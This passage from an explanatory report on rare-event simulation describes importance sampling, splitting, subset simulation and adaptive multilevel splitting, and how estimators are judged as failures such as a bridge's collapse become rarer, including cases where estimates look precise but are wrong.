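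If φ is the input distribution, no weight can exceed 1/δ. With δ at 10%, the mean square of a run's contribution is at most ten times that of plain Monte Carlo, so when p is small the variance is at most about ten times as large. This bound is useful when p is one in a hundred, but it guarantees very little when p is one in ten million, because plain Monte Carlo is impractical there. A φ with heavier tails near the failures would protect better, but choosing it requires some of the knowledge that learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

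### Why many inputs cause trouble

The divergence also determines roughly how many runs importance sampling needs. In 2018 Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved that the critical number is about

e^D(g*, g)

where g is the proposal. With many more runs than this, the estimate is close to p. With many fewer, it is almost certainly too low, because the runs that should contribute most of the probability have not yet turned up. Both statements require that the logarithm of the weight does not vary too much among natural failures. For plain Monte Carlo the critical number is 1/p, the number of runs in which the analyst can expect one failure. For the normal proposal centred at 5.19 it is about 5. It marks the point at which an estimate starts to be worth something, and a relative error of 10% takes many more runs.

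Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced this approximate threshold with an exact condition. As the event becomes rarer, the estimate converges on p if and only if the number of runs grows faster than the weight divided by p for nearly all natural failures. Producing many failing runs is necessary but not sufficient. For a flat failure boundary, they proved that the narrow normal proposal meets the condition however slowly the number of runs grows. Its estimate can converge despite having infinite variance because the divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, so a rare, enormous weight hardly affects it. They suspect that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than this proposal once there are enough runs for both to work.

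Divergences add up over independent inputs, so their effects on the critical number of runs multiply. If the analyst fits the centres of all 1,500 of the bridge's inputs to 100 equally weighted runs, each fitted centre will be off by about 0.1, even for inputs that have nothing to do with failure. Each error adds 0.1²/2, or 0.005, to the divergence. Over 1,500 inputs that adds 7.5, which multiplies the critical number by e^7.5, or about 1,800. With only 25 runs to fit, each centre is off by about 0.2 and the factor is 10¹³. The weights degenerate, meaning that a few runs carry nearly all of the total.

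Covariance matrices are harder still to estimate, since a matrix for 1,500 inputs has more than a million separate entries. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, proved that the number of runs needed must grow faster than the number of inputs, d. In the worst cases it grows like d^(1/λ), where λ is the current proposal's variance in its narrowest direction, on a scale where the input distribution has variance 1. Ten times as many inputs then require a hundred times as many runs if λ is 1/2, and ten thousand times as many if λ is 1/4. The proof assumes that failure depends on only a few combinations of the inputs and that p does not shrink towards zero as inputs are added. The best-fitting proposal is often very narrow across the failure boundary (its variance in the worked example was 0.03), so a better fit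 can make the next matrix harder to estimate.

One of their tests spread the worked example over 100 inputs and defined failure as a sum above 50, so p was again 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. With 10,000 fitting runs per round, the standard method with a full covariance matrix either failed to converge or gave errors close to 100%. The method gave satisfactory results when it adjusted the variance only along the direction of the fitted centre and left it at 1 in every other direction. The same restriction worked on a financial problem with 334 inputs, but a problem with a curved failure boundary remained difficult.

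Another remedy is to fit the proposal without weights. A Markov chain whose moves stay inside the failure event can produce approximate samples from g* without knowing p, and the analyst can then fit the proposal to them with ordinary averages. Kroese and colleagues tried this on 80 biased coins, each with a 10% chance of heads, where failure meant getting at least 48 heads and had probability 8.10 × 10⁻²⁸. The standard method used 50,000 draws for fitting and typically gave 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%, which puts the true value more than five reported standard deviations away. The Markov chain version used 10,000 draws and gave 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 1%. The chain has to start from an input that fails, which is easy to write down for coins but has to be searched for in a problem like the failure of a bridge.

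## How do splitting and subset simulation work?

The Markov chain in the coin example had to start from an input that already failed. Multilevel splitting and subset simulation reach such inputs in stages. Both start with ordinary draws from the input distribution and need no importance weights.

### A product of larger probabilities

Suppose the bridge fails when its deck swings more than 60 centimetres. The engineer picks a series of rising thresholds b₁, b₂ and so on, the last of which, b_L, is the real threshold b. Let E₁ be the set of earthquakes that push the deck past b₁, E₂ the set that push it past b₂, and so on. Any earthquake that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so each event contains the next, and

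p = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(E_L | E_{L−1})

If each factor is 0.1, the product of six is one in a million. Estimating one factor from n independent runs gives a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n), or 9/n. When the six estimates are independent and their errors are small, the squared relative errors add up, so the product's is 54/n. A relative error of 10% then takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

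Samples for the later factors are hard to obtain. The second factor requires earthquakes that have already passed b₁, in their natural proportions, and the sixth requires earthquakes that have passed b₅, which only one in 100,000 does. Splitting and subset simulation obtain these samples in different ways.

### Splitting a run in progress

In splitting, the simulator saves its complete state when the deck first passes b₁ and starts R copies from there. Each copy gets fresh shaking that continues as a natural earthquake might. Any copy that later passes b₂ splits again.

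Take 1,000 initial runs, crossing probabilities of 0.1 and R = 10. About 100 runs reach b₁ and become 1,000 copies, about 100 of those reach b₂, and so on until about 100 runs fail. The five splits have multiplied the number of runs by 10⁵, so the estimate is

100/(1,000 × 10⁵) = 10⁻⁶

This estimate is unbiased for any fixed levels and any R, because each split replaces one run with R copies weighted 1/R each, which leaves the expected total unchanged.

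The choice of R still matters a lot. With R = 20, the number of runs doubles at every level, and 32,000 start from b₅, most descended from a few ancestors. With R = 5, the number halves at every level, so only about 31 runs start from b₅ and three fail. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, credit Glasserman and colleagues and Agnès Lagnoux with showing that the best compromise is to space the levels so that the crossing probabilities are equal and to set R to one over that probability.

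A variant called fixed effort keeps the number of runs from exploding. It starts the same number of runs from every level, choosing their starting points from the states in which earlier runs first crossed that level. It then multiplies the fractions of runs that reach the next level to estimate the failure probability. If no run gets from one level to the next, the estimate is zero.

RESTART, a version of splitting from the 1990s, merges the copies of a run when they fall below the level at which they split. Most runs that pass a level soon drop below it again, and following ten copies of each would waste computing time.

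All these versions need a simulator that can stop, save its state and continue with new random numbers. They also cannot vary anything that the simulator fixes at the start. For example, every copy inherits the bridge stiffness of the original run, even when the stiffness is uncertain. Beck and Zuev give this limitation and the restriction to systems that develop over time as the main drawbacks of splitting.

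Splitting can also fail to reach the rare event when the time allowed is short. Beck and Zuev tested it on the Lorenz equations, a small chaotic model of convection, with random forcing added. The rare event was leaving a certain region within a given period. With 10,000 plain runs per period, they saw no exits in periods shorter than 15 seconds. Splitting with 2,000 runs per level still gave an estimate of zero for periods shorter than 12 seconds. They report no such cutoff for subset simulation with Markov chains.

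*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) points out that fixed-level splitting is unbiased in theory, but that existing implementations are generally biased when the simulated process is continuous in time. One reason is that a computer checks the process only at separate instants and can miss a brief crossing of a level between them. Cérou and Guyader had to choose a small time step for this reason, and note that the resulting error is hard to quantify. The bridge simulator avoids the problem if the engineer defines failure by the deck's position at the instants the simulator computes.

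### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 for structures with many uncertain inputs. It treats the whole earthquake record as a single point with 1,500 coordinates, so it also works for static problems, such as a dam under an uncertain load, where nothing develops over time. The simulator only has to return a score for each input. The method chooses its thresholds as it goes:

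1. Draw n inputs from the input distribution, run the simulator on each and rank the runs by score.
2. Set the first threshold just below the scores of the top 10%.
3. Use the inputs of those runs as seeds. From each seed, make nine moves of a Markov chain that never leaves the event E₁. Seeds and moves together make n samples again.
4. Rank the new samples, set the next threshold in the same way and repeat step 3 from the new top 10%.
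5. Stop when at least 10% of the samples at some level pass the real threshold b. The estimate is 0.1 for each intermediate threshold, multiplied together and then by the fraction of the last sample that fails.

If n is 1,000 and 120 samples fail after five intermediate thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.12, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The seeds already have scores, so each new level requires only 900 runs, and the total is 5,500.

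Each move of the chain changes an earthquake slightly while keeping it both plausible and violent enough. Au and Beck's version, a modification of the Metropolis algorithm from 1953, has two stages. The first goes through the 1,500 numbers one at a time:

- Draw a candidate value from a symmetric distribution centred on the current value.
- Divide the input density at the candidate by the density at the current value.
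- Accept the candidate with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the current value.

For a standard normal input whose current value is 1.0, the algorithm always accepts a candidate of 0.6 and accepts a candidate of 1.5 with probability e^(−0.625), or 54%. The second stage runs the simulator on the resulting record. If the deck still passes the current threshold, the chain moves to the new record. Otherwise, the chain stays where it is and the algorithm counts the old record again.

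The first stage on its own would preserve the input distribution f, and the second restricts the samples to the current event. Markov chains usually need a warm-up period, but these don't because their seeds already come from the right distribution.

The ordinary Metropolis algorithm accepts or rejects all the components together, which works badly with many inputs. If each of the bridge's 1,500 numbers moves by about one standard deviation, the squared distance from the origin typically rises from about 1,500 to about 3,000. The density then falls by a factor of e⁷⁵⁰, so the algorithm almost never accepts the move. When the algorithm accepts or rejects each component separately, about 70% of them change, and only the test against the threshold can keep the chain from moving.

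For normal inputs there is an even simpler move, which Guyader and Cérou (2016) describe in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. It adds independent normal noise W to the current input x and shrinks the result:

new x = (x + σW)/√(1 + σ²)

The shrinking keeps the variance at 1, so the first stage needs no acceptance test. If σ is too large, most new records fall below the threshold and the chain stays where it is, but if σ is too small, the chain accepts nearly every move and each one changes the record very little. Beck and Zuev suggest tuning σ until the chain accepts 30% to 50% of moves.

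### How accurate is subset simulation?

The samples within a chain resemble one another, so they carry less information than independent ones. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015) express this in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* with a factor 1 + γ, which multiplies the squared relative error at each level. If γ is 3, four chain samples carry as much information as one independent sample.

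Let p₀ be the fraction that survives each level and N the total number of runs. The number of levels is about ln(1/p)/ln(1/p₀). If the errors at different levels are independent, adding them up gives the formula that Beck and Zuev report, with r = 2:

squared relative error = [(1 + γ)(1 − p₀)/(N p₀)] × [ln(1/p)/ln(1/p₀)]^r

The number of levels is squared because the errors of all the levels add up, which contributes one factor, and the levels share the N runs, which contributes the other. With p₀ = 0.1, γ = 3 and p = 10⁻⁶, the first bracket is 36/N and the second, which is squared, is 6, so the squared relative error is 1,296/N. A relative error of 30% therefore takes 14,400 runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 11 million, about 770 times as many. Going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would multiply the runs needed by 1,000 for plain Monte Carlo but by only 2.25 for subset simulation.

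The exponent r can be as high as 3 because the levels are not independent. The survivors of one level seed the next, so an unlucky set of seeds can affect every later level. With r = 3, a 30% error at one in a million would take 86,400 runs. Beck and Zuev say that r = 2 fits numerical experiments well, but Papaioannou and colleagues warn that assuming independent levels usually understates the error. A safer check is to repeat the whole calculation several times and look at the spread of the estimates.

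Efficiency is not very sensitive to p₀. If γ stays the same, the formula gives about 10% fewer runs at p₀ = 0.2 than at 0.1, and nearly three times as many at 0.01 as at 0.1. Papaioannou and colleagues cite a study that found similar efficiency for p₀ between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Engineers rarely know in advance where to set fixed levels for splitting. The runs die out if there are too few levels, and the simulation spends its time on bookkeeping if there are too many. A trial run using about 10% of the computing effort can set the levels. Cérou and Guyader instead set them during the main simulation, a method they called adaptive multilevel splitting.

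Their algorithm follows n runs to the end and records the highest score each reached. It keeps the best k runs, sets the next level at the highest score among the others, and replaces those others with new runs that start from that level. Each round multiplies the estimate by k/n. They tested it on a continuous-time random walk that starts at 1 and drifts steadily towards 0, estimating the probability that it reaches 12 before 0. The exact probability is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 20,000 runs per round gave an error of about 5%. They also proved that, for one-dimensional processes, adaptive levels give the same variance as the best fixed levels when there are many runs. Guyader and Cérou later extended this result to the general static case.

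The variance falls as k approaches n. The extreme case drops only one run at a time, a version that Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018) analyse in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*:

1. Simulate n runs, each until it either fails or returns to safety, and record the highest score of each.
2. Remove the run with the lowest of these scores.
3. Pick one of the other runs at random and copy it up to the moment when it first passes the removed run's highest score. Continue the copy from there with fresh randomness.
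4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all n runs have failed.

If this takes J replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/n)^J, because each replacement removes one run in n.

In the ideal case, each new run is an independent draw from the runs that get past the current level. J then follows a Poisson distribution with mean n ln(1/p). Averaging (1 − 1/n)^J over that distribution gives exactly p, and the squared relative error is

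p^(−1/n) − 1 ≈ ln(1/p)/n

For p = 10⁻⁶, the squared relative error is about 13.8/n, so keeping n = 1,382 runs at a time gives a relative error of 10%. The algorithm makes about 19,000 replacements, which brings the total to about 20,500 runs, many of them only partial.

| Method, for p = 10⁻⁶ | Squared relative error with N runs in all | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1,000,000/N | 100 million |
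| Subset simulation, γ = 3 and r = 2 | 1,296/N | 130,000 |
| Six equal levels, independent samples | 324/N | 32,400 |
| One run replaced at a time, ideal case | 205/N | 20,500 |

The last two rows are best cases. Replacing one run at a time also makes poor use of a computer that could simulate hundreds in parallel, so dropping many runs at once may be quicker in practice, despite the larger variance.

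Subset simulation has a small bias because it uses the same samples to set the thresholds and seed the next level. Papaioannou and colleagues put this bias at order 1/N, where N is the number of samples per level, which is negligible compared with the sampling error. Adaptive splitting can avoid bias. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved this for ideal resampling in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, regardless of how many runs the algorithm drops at each step.

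Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, then proved that the estimate is unbiased for simulations that advance in discrete time steps, with any number of runs and any score function. Copied runs often share the stretch that contains their highest score, so several can tie for the lowest maximum. The proof requires the algorithm to drop all the tied runs together. If three runs out of 100 tie, the algorithm must multiply the estimate by 0.97, because using 0.99 would make the estimate too high.

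### Why the score function decides the efficiency

An unbiased estimate can still have a huge variance, depending largely on the score function. The ideal figure of ln(1/p)/n holds only for a score under which all runs at the same level have the same chance of going on to fail. Cérou and colleagues proved that for any other score the variance has an extra term, which grows with the differences between those chances.

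Guyader and Cérou give a similar formula for fixed levels, and an example shows how large the extra term can be. Suppose that at one of the six levels only one run in a hundred can still lead to failure, while the rest have reached the same score in a harmless way. The squared relative error rises from 54/n to at least 1,044/n. With 5,400 runs per level, the relative error is at least 44%, compared with 10% in the ideal case. A simulation that loses the few promising runs will give an estimate that is far too low, and its output will give no sign of the error.

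The best possible score is the probability of failure from the current state, called the committor. Its value at the start of a run is p, so an engineer who could calculate it would not need to simulate. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, Rolland and Simonnet (2014) found that the statistics of adaptive splitting matched theoretical predictions when they used the committor as the score, but departed markedly from them when they used other scores during transitions.

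For the bridge, the deck's displacement is a natural score, though a deck far out and still moving outwards is in more danger than one swinging back. Systems made of components that break and get repaired have no such obvious score. A common automatic method counts the fewest further events, such as breakdowns and repairs, that would lead to failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) shows how this method can go wrong when the events depend on timers.

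Their example is a system that runs on grid power with a battery as backup. The battery fails between 9.8 and 12 time units after it starts working, and its repair takes at most 0.1. The grid first fails between 18 and 20. The system goes down if the grid fails while the battery is under repair. The first battery failure can't bring the system down, because it comes by time 12 and the repair is over by 12.1, before the grid can fail. Counting events is therefore misleading, since it puts a run in which the battery has just failed one step from system failure. The shortest possible route to system failure has four events: the battery fails, gets repaired and fails again, and then the grid fails. The second battery failure cannot come before 19.6, so the grid also has to last at least that long, close to its limit of 20.

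Dengler and colleagues derive a better score by searching backwards from the failure. For each state of the system, the search finds the timer values from which failure is possible within a given number of events. If the battery's timer starts at 9.9 and the grid's at 19.9, failure is four events away. If the grid's timer starts at 18.4 instead, failure takes at least 14 events.

They tested this on a system of four components that has to fail in a particular order within a time limit. A 30-hour plain simulation with 318 million runs put the probability at about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. Each method then had 30 minutes:

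| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, score ignores timers | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, score uses timers, search 10 events deep | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, score uses timers, search 22 events deep | 11 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The plain estimate is based on a single failure in 5.4 million runs, so its margin is misleadingly small. At the true probability, the same number of runs should give a margin of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Splitting with the poor score was therefore no better than plain simulation. With the ten-event search, splitting reached a precision that plain simulation would need about nine hours to match. Searching deeper made the result worse, because failure needs only ten events and the extra levels used up computing time. These figures come from one trial per method, on a model that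 Dengler and colleagues designed to show the advantage of using timers.

A score based on timers has a weakness, because simulators usually draw a component's lifetime when it starts working, and every copy of a run then inherits the same lifetimes. If the grid's timer started at 18.4, splitting can't make the grid last until 19.9. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, redraw the remaining lifetimes during the run, given the time that has already passed. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and lets the copies continue differently. The score then depends on which lifetimes are still possible. They prove that when no timer has an upper limit, this score is the same as the simple count of events, so the more computationally demanding search has no benefit.

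They also remove runs that can no longer fail before the time limit. In tests of 13 score functions on three systems, with failure probabilities between 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, the best choice depended on the system. Redrawing lifetimes helped most in a large system that fails only under particular combinations of timings. It helped much less in a pair of queues, where removing runs early when they could no longer fail brought a clearer gain because it left time for more simulations.

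## How is an estimator judged as the event becomes rarer?

In the worked example, a normal proposal centred at the threshold of 5 reaches a 10% relative error in about 570 runs. To test whether a method also works for rarer events, statisticians make the event rarer and work out how fast the required number of runs grows. For the bridge, they might raise the failure threshold from 60 centimetres to 80, then 100, and so on, which gives a family of failure events whose probability p tends to zero. The family is a mathematical device, since a real bridge has only one threshold. A method can do well on one family and badly on another that contains the same event.

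### The definitions

Let Y be one run's contribution to the estimate, with mean p and standard deviation σ. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, define the properties in this table, which starts with the strongest.

| Property | Condition as p tends to zero | Runs needed for a fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing relative error | σ/p → 0 | Eventually one |
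| Bounded relative error | σ/p stays below a fixed limit | Never more than a fixed number |
| Logarithmic efficiency | ln(mean square of Y)/ln p → 2 | May grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/p |

The last column follows from the relative error of N independent runs, which is σ/(p√N).

For plain Monte Carlo, the mean square is p, so the ratio of its logarithm to log p is 1. No unbiased method can have a ratio above 2, because the mean square is never less than p². If the ratio tends to 1.8, the mean square is roughly p^1.8, and the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows roughly like (1/p)^0.2.

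A relative error that vanishes is also bounded. If the relative error is bounded, the mean square is at most a constant times p². The constant doesn't affect the limiting ratio of their logarithms, so the method is logarithmically efficient. The reverse implications generally fail. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out an exception in models of highly reliable computer systems, where p and the mean square often both shrink like powers of the components' failure rate. When they do, logarithmic efficiency implies that the mean square shrinks at the same rate as p², so the relative error is bounded.

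All these properties concern the simulator's failure probability, and even a vanishing relative error leaves the model-form error unchanged.

### The normal example at any threshold

Let failure mean that a standard normal variable Z exceeds c, and centre the proposal at c. The calculation for threshold 5 carries over, and the mean square divided by p² is

e^(c²) × P(Z > 2c)/P(Z > c)²

For large x, P(Z > x) is close to e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). Substituting this for both probabilities cancels the exponentials and leaves c√(2π)/2, or about 1.25c.

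| Threshold c | p | Mean square divided by p² | Runs for 10% | Runs for 10%, plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 | 340 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 570 | 350 million |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 12.7 | 1,200 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 25.2 | 2,400 | 3.6 × 10⁹⁰ |

The number of runs needed for a given relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer, so the method does not have bounded relative error. But the threshold c grows only like the square root of ln(1/p), so the method is logarithmically efficient. In practice the lack of a bound hardly matters here, since raising the threshold from 10 to 20 makes the event about 10⁶⁵ times rarer and only doubles the work.

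Losing logarithmic efficiency is more serious. If the analyst centres the proposal at a fixed multiple a of the threshold, the ratio of logarithms tends to 1 + 2a − a², which reaches 2 only when a is 1. At a = 0.6 the ratio is 1.84, so the number of runs needed grows roughly like (1/p)^0.16. At a = 2 the ratio is 1, the same as for plain Monte Carlo, which is why a proposal centred at 10 did badly for the threshold of 5.

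Owen's alternative, which adds an exponential variable to the threshold, does better than any of these. If the exponential variable has mean 1/c, the relative variance per run is about 5/c⁴ for large c, so the relative error goes to zero as c grows. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove that whenever the relative error goes to zero, the distribution of the runs converges to the zero-variance proposal.

### Splitting on the same scale

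The amount of computing a splitting estimate needs depends on how many copies the simulation makes, so comparing variances alone would be unfair. Glasserman and colleagues multiply the variance by the expected amount of computing, because doubling the computing halves the variance.

In an ideal case for splitting, every run that reaches one of k levels has the same chance, say 0.1, of reaching the next, so p = 10⁻ᵏ. A single estimate starts with ten runs and replaces each success with ten copies. Its relative variance is 0.9k and it uses 10k runs on average, so the product of the two is 9k². A 10% relative error therefore takes 32,400 runs when p is one in a million, as before, and about 130,000 when p is one in a trillion. If runs from higher levels take longer because they have further to fall back before they end, the computing time needed can grow like k³ instead of k². Since k is proportional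 to ln(1/p), ideal splitting is logarithmically efficient in both cases, but its relative error for a fixed computing time grows without bound as p shrinks.

With five or 20 copies instead of ten, the required computation grows roughly like 2ᵏ, or (1/p)^0.3. This is still far slower than for plain Monte Carlo, but the method is no longer logarithmically efficient. When the ideal number of copies is not whole, the simulation can choose randomly between the whole numbers on either side. For a crossing probability of 0.4, the ideal number is 2.5, so it would make two or three copies with equal probability.

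Glasserman and colleagues extend the result to systems that can enter each level through only a limited number of states. A bridge is not such a system, because its deck can pass a given displacement at any speed. In *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) looked for the conditions that splitting needs in more general systems. They found that the levels must be consistent with the most likely path to failure, and that even with well-chosen levels the method is often not logarithmically efficient.

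The easiest way to reach a level may not lead on to failure. If the share of promising runs at some level shrinks like a power of p, the number of runs must grow like a power of 1/p to keep even a few of them. However, *On efficiency of multilevel splitting* presents a logarithmically efficient splitting scheme for systems that must enter a rare set before a forbidden one. The scheme is based only on a large-deviations analysis, whereas importance sampling based on the same analysis sometimes needs further changes.

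Multiplying by the average computing time is not enough to compare estimators in every case. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that when run lengths vary enormously, a fixed allowance of computing time may run out before even one run finishes.

### What the limits hide

A limit as p tends to zero may be a poor guide to a probability of one in a thousand. Fuh, Jia and Kou (2023), in *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks*, criticise exponential tilting on these grounds because it maximises the rate at which the variance shrinks instead of minimising the variance itself. They focus on probabilities between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, which banks may have to estimate for thousands of portfolio positions every day. The loss is slight in the normal example. At a threshold of 2, where p is 2.3%, the best centre is about 2.2, and using it saves only 3% of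 the runs. Fuh and colleagues study harder models, in which unobserved quantities such as volatility drive the outcome, and they choose the proposal by minimising the variance directly.

The limits also omit factors that depend on the number of inputs. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, study failures that require each of d normal inputs to exceed its own threshold. If the inputs are independent, every threshold is c and the analyst centres each input at c, then the mean square divided by p² is its one-input value raised to the power d, or about (1.25c)ᵈ for large c. For fixed d, this grows only as a power of c, so the method is still logarithmically efficient.

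Suppose there are ten such inputs and c = 0.77, which gives the same p as the worked example, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A 10% relative error now takes about 400,000 runs instead of 570, partly because only one run in 1,024 exceeds all ten thresholds. The method is logarithmically efficient when the event becomes rarer because c rises, but if c stays at 0.77 and the number of inputs grows instead, the ratio of logarithms is only about 1.45. The extra runs are needed because of the shape of the failure event, a corner where ten boundaries meet, not because of the number of inputs itself.

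The definitions use the true variance, but the engineer has to estimate it from the same runs to get an error bar, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the fourth moment of Y. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that even bounded relative error does not control the fourth moment. This is not a problem in the normal example, where the estimated variance has a relative error of about 14% with 570 runs at threshold 5. That error stays roughly the same at higher thresholds if the number of runs grows in proportion to c.

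Their counterexample is a system with two parts of each of two types, which fails when both parts of one type are down. A small number ε controls the failure rates, and at ε = 0.1 the failure probability p is about one in a million. Under their proposal, nearly every run follows the most likely route to failure and contributes almost exactly p, and the relative error vanishes as ε shrinks. But at ε = 0.1, about one run in a trillion starts with a failure of the other type and can contribute 10,000 times p. Such runs barely affect the variance, yet they make the fourth moment divided by p⁴ grow without limit as ε shrinks. L'Ecuyer and colleagues repair the proposal by making these runs more common.

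### Is the variance too strict a test?

An analyst who makes a few thousand runs will almost certainly not see a one-in-a-trillion event. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that such events can dominate an estimator's variance, so a method can work well in practice even when its variance makes it look very inefficient.

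One of their examples can be adapted to the worked example by counting Z below −10 as a failure, as well as Z above 5, and keeping the proposal centred at 5. A run below −10 would then have a weight of at least e^62.5, or about 10²⁷. By the variance formula, a 10% relative error now takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹ runs, far more than plain Monte Carlo needs. Yet the proposal produces a value below −10 only about once in 10⁵⁰ runs. Such values account for less than 10⁻¹⁶ of p, so an analyst who makes 570 runs will get the same accuracy as before.

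Bai and colleagues therefore ask directly how likely the estimate is to be close to p when the number of runs grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. They call a method strongly probabilistically efficient if the gap between the estimate and p, divided by p, tends to zero with probability approaching 1. The weak version only requires this fraction to stay below some limit smaller than 1 with high probability. Every logarithmically efficient method is strongly probabilistically efficient, but the reverse is false.

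Bai and colleagues prove that, under standard large-deviations conditions, tilting towards the single most probable failure point is enough, provided that there are finitely many locally most probable points and one is more probable than all the others. This changes the usual advice, which is to cover every such point with a mixture.

One test of this used a ten-step random walk that fails if it ever rises above a threshold, which gives ten points to aim at. With 10,000 runs, aiming at the best point alone gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of error of 0.52 × 10⁻⁸, while a mixture of all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 1.12 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the mixture's runs went to points that contribute little to the failure probability. At a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, however, the margin was more than twice as wide with one point as with two, possibly because of a single large weight.

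In the other test, Bai and colleagues added random noise to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and estimated the probability that a small neural network would misread it. Finding the first 100 failure points took a week of computing, and there were probably many more. Estimates based on one to 41 points were nearly the same, and they agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever the event was common enough to check.

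Bai and colleagues recommend probabilistic efficiency as a complement to the variance criteria, for problems in which nobody can find all the points. When someone can find them all, they consider the variance criteria safer, because probabilistic efficiency holds only if the number of runs is not too large.

To show how accuracy depends on the number of runs, Choi and Glynn let that number grow like e^(rn), where n is the number of independent inputs being averaged. If the relative error of the estimate shrinks like e^(−δn), they call δ the logarithmic relative accuracy. They prove that a method is logarithmically efficient exactly when δ = r/2 for every r, which is the familiar rule that four times as many runs halve the error. For other methods, δ can rise with r, level off, and rise again at larger r.

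In one example, the inputs are standard normal, failure means that their average is above 1 or below −1.2, and the proposal shifts the mean of every input to 1. With n = 20 inputs, the failure probability p is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the lower region contributes 1% of it. About 50,000 runs are enough to estimate the upper region's contribution to within 1%. More runs then barely help, because the estimate settles 1% too low and the proposal reaches the lower region less than once in 10²² runs on average. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 2.6 billion runs for a 1% error, but it keeps improving with more runs and becomes more accurate than the shifted proposal.

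Choi and Glynn conclude that the better estimator depends on the computing budget and the accuracy required. Few users need a rare probability to within 1%, so the shifted proposal would usually be the sensible choice here. Calculating δ requires the large-deviations rates under both the input distribution and the proposal, so δ is easier to use for textbook sums than for a real structure such as a bridge. The shifted proposal in this example also moves the inputs toward the larger of the two failure regions. If the analyst had known only about the lower region and shifted the inputs to −1.2, the estimate would have settled at about 1% of the true value.

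## When do these estimators give precise but wrong answers?

Let Z be a standard normal variable again, and let failure mean that Z is above 4 or below −4.2. The analyst knows only about the upper region and centres the proposal at 4. A million runs give an estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, with a reported relative error of 0.2%. But that is the probability of the upper region alone. The lower region adds 1.33 × 10⁻⁵, so p is 4.50 × 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 30% too low, an error about 200 times the reported standard deviation.

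The estimator is unbiased, because the proposal can produce any value of Z. But it produces a value below −4.2 with probability 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the chance that a million runs include one is about one in eight billion. Such a run would have a weight of at least 5.9 × 10¹⁰ and would raise the estimate to 59,000 or more, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The average estimate over all possible studies equals p only because it includes these rare, huge values.

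The missing runs also dominate the variance. The true relative variance is 1.8 × 10¹⁵ per run, but the analyst sees only failures above 4 and estimates it at about 4.5. If failure had meant only Z > 4, the same million inputs would have produced the same failures with the same weights, and the estimate would have been right. The analyst therefore can't tell the two problems apart from these runs alone. This estimate looks excellent, whereas an estimate of zero, which can also happen in tests of language models, would at least look suspicious.

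The usual guide to the number of runs, e^D, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also fails here, giving only about 85,000. It assumes that the logarithm of the weight varies little among natural failures, but the logarithm averages −9 in the upper region and 26 in the lower one. The exact condition of Beh and colleagues correctly shows that the analyst would need far more than 10¹⁵ runs, because the weight divided by p is above 10¹⁵ for 30% of natural failures. But applying this condition requires knowing about the lower region.

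Plain Monte Carlo would do better with the same million runs. It would produce about 32 failures above 4 and 13 below −4.2, for a relative error of 15%.

### The counterexamples of Glasserman and Wang

In 1997 Glasserman and Wang published examples in which the proposal derived from large-deviations theory performs very badly. Bai and colleagues reuse one in which each of m independent inputs is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1. Failure occurs when the average of the inputs is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The upper region is much more probable, so the standard method tilts every input until its mean is 1.5, which requires t = 0.62. This tilt is logarithmically efficient for the upper region alone.

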